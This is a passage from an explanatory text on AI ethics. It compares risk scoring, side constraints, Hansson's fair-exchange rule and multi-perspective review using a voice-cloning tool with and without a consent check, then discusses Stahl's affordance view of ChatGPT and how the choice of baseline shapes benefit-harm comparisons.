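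For the net score, a rater might give the benefit a likelihood of 3 and a size of 3, for a score of 9. Losing $20,000 to somebody who sounds like your grandson could also have a severity of 3, but its likelihood depends on whether the rater considers everyone or a single adult. It is almost certain that somebody will lose money, which gives a likelihood of 3, a harm score of 9 and a net score of 0. The chance for any one adult is only one in 10,000, which gives a likelihood of 1, a harm score of 3 and a net score of +6. The consent check cuts the number of victims from 100 a year to 20, but neither net score changes, because it is still almost certain that somebody loses money and still unlikely that any one person does.

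Someone who believes in side constraints might hold that nobody may copy a voice without its owner's consent. The fraudsters break this rule. If the rule also forbids knowingly making such copying easy, the company must not release the tool without the check, even if the tool would help ten million patients. Even with the check, 20 people will still become victims, so Nozick's question arises again.

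Hansson does not prescribe any arithmetic, but comparing each group's gains and losses is one way to apply his rule. If every adult is equally likely to need the tool one day, the benefit is worth $5 a year per adult. The expected loss is $18 a year for people over 75 (90 ÷ 100,000 × $20,000) and about 22 cents for younger adults. Without the check, older people can therefore expect to lose more than they gain.

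With the check, the benefit is $4.90 per adult, or $4.50 if everyone shares the cost of the check. The expected loss falls to $3.60 for older people and about 4 cents for the rest. Both groups now gain on average, but older people gain 90 cents and younger people gain nearly five times as much, so the system may still not be equitable. The company could repay the remaining victims for $400,000 a year, or about $41 per patient, but this would not restore their confidence in answering the phone.

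| Method | Release without the check | Release with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Total in money | +$3 million | +$4.1 million |
| Net score | 0 or +6 | 0 or +6 |
| Side constraint on copying without consent | Forbidden, if it covers making copying easy | Allowed, if a small remaining chance of fraud is not a violation |
| Hansson's fair exchange | Fails for people over 75 | Passes more easily if the company repays victims |

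If the government considered banning the tool instead, a court could ask whether a ban would work, since fraudsters might download another tool. It could also ask whether the consent check would achieve nearly as much as a ban while letting 9,800 patients keep their voices.

In this example, every method except the net score favours the check or is at least compatible with it. If the check excluded 9,000 patients, however, the benefit would fall to $500,000 and the total would be a loss of $300,000. The sum in money would then favour releasing the tool without the check, which the side constraint would still forbid. A compiler can therefore avoid a good deal of argument by working out whether the methods give different answers in the case at hand before trying to decide which is right.

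### Several perspectives without a total

A project team can also examine a system from several ethical perspectives in turn, without combining the results. One version uses the seven requirements in the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which include privacy, transparency and accountability. For each requirement, the team considers consequences, duties and rights, relationships between people, and virtues at the level of individuals, organisations and society.

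For the voice tool, the team might start with consequences and count patients and victims. If it considered duties, it would ask about the consent of the person whose voice is copied. If it considered relationships, it might notice that a grandmother who can no longer trust a familiar voice may stop answering the telephone. This kind of harm affects far more people than the 100 victims, and the calculation leaves it out. If it considered virtue, it might ask whether the tool encourages honesty, for instance by telling listeners that they are hearing a copy.

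Not every perspective helps with every requirement. Virtue ethics, for example, adds little to the question of whether software resists attacks, which needs technical tests. The team should also avoid mixing the perspectives, as it would if it calculated how much one group's right is worth compared with another's. After listing the issues, the team discusses them with people inside and outside the organisation, then chooses between designs and tests them.

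This approach is good at finding issues, and it shows disagreements that a single total would hide. However, it has no rule for choosing between perspectives when they conflict. If the consequences favour releasing the tool without the check but the duty of consent forbids it, the result depends on who takes part in the discussion and who has the final say. A company that has already decided to release a product could carefully list every concern and then release it unchanged.

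### Whether a whole technology can have a balance

Stahl's later work gives a reason to doubt that "ChatGPT" or "generative AI" is the right thing to weigh. Stahl borrows the idea of affordances from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for what an object lets a particular creature do. A flat surface at an adult's knee height affords sitting to an adult, but not to a small child. Affordances also depend on the surroundings, so a bicycle affords travel on a road but not in a swamp.

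Stahl likewise holds that the ethical qualities of ChatGPT depend on its user and surroundings. A chatbot may deepen someone's loneliness by replacing human company, or ease it by helping them arrange to meet friends. Generated code can help a student cheat in an assignment or an aid worker finish a relief system sooner. He concludes that ChatGPT is neither intrinsically good nor bad, and may be both at once.

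Institutions can also change the balance of benefits and harms. Stahl argues that a university that treats every use of ChatGPT as cheating helps make cheating one of the tool's purposes. The benefit grows if the university instead teaches students to use the tool openly and show what they contributed. He therefore recommends that regulators act tentatively and watch how their rules change people's behaviour.

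This usefully corrects any list that treats harms as fixed properties of a product, but it has limits. Even if a university permits generated essays, a student who never learns to build an argument is still worse off. Developers also remain responsible when the surroundings contribute to a harm. In the voice example, fraud depends on telephone networks, banks and criminals, but the company could prevent four-fifths of it on its own with a consent check.

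Weighing benefits against harms also requires an alternative to compare with. The $3 million in the voice example is measured against a country that has no such tool. Releasing the tool without a check loses $1.1 million compared with releasing it with one. Neither figure applies to "voice cloning" by itself, because no alternative has been specified.

The same is true of much larger decisions. A government considering a pause in training more capable AI systems has to judge the technology broadly, but it would still be choosing between a future with the pause and one without. Its officials would have to guess how long other countries would wait, what researchers would learn in the meantime, and which treatments or disasters the pause would delay. Their estimate could be useful if they published these guesses, few of which would fit on a scale from 1 to 3.
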